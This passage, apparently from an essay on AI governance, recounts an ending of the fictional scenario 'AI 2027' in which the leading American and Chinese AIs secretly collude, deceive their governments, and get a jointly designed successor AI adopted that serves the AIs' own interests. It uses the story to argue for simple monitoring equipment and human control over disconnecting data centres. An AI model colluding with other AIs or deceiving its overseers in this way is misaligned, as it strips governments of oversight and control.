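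Automated monitoring would bring its own risk if governments used advanced AI to run it. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, the leading American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate while the two governments believe they are making peace with each other. As part of the deal, the governments accept a new AI that the two AIs designed together, but it serves its designers' interests. Although the story isn't evidence that rival AIs would collude, it gives both countries a reason to use simple monitoring equipment that their own engineers understand, and to keep humans in control of disconnecting a data centre.
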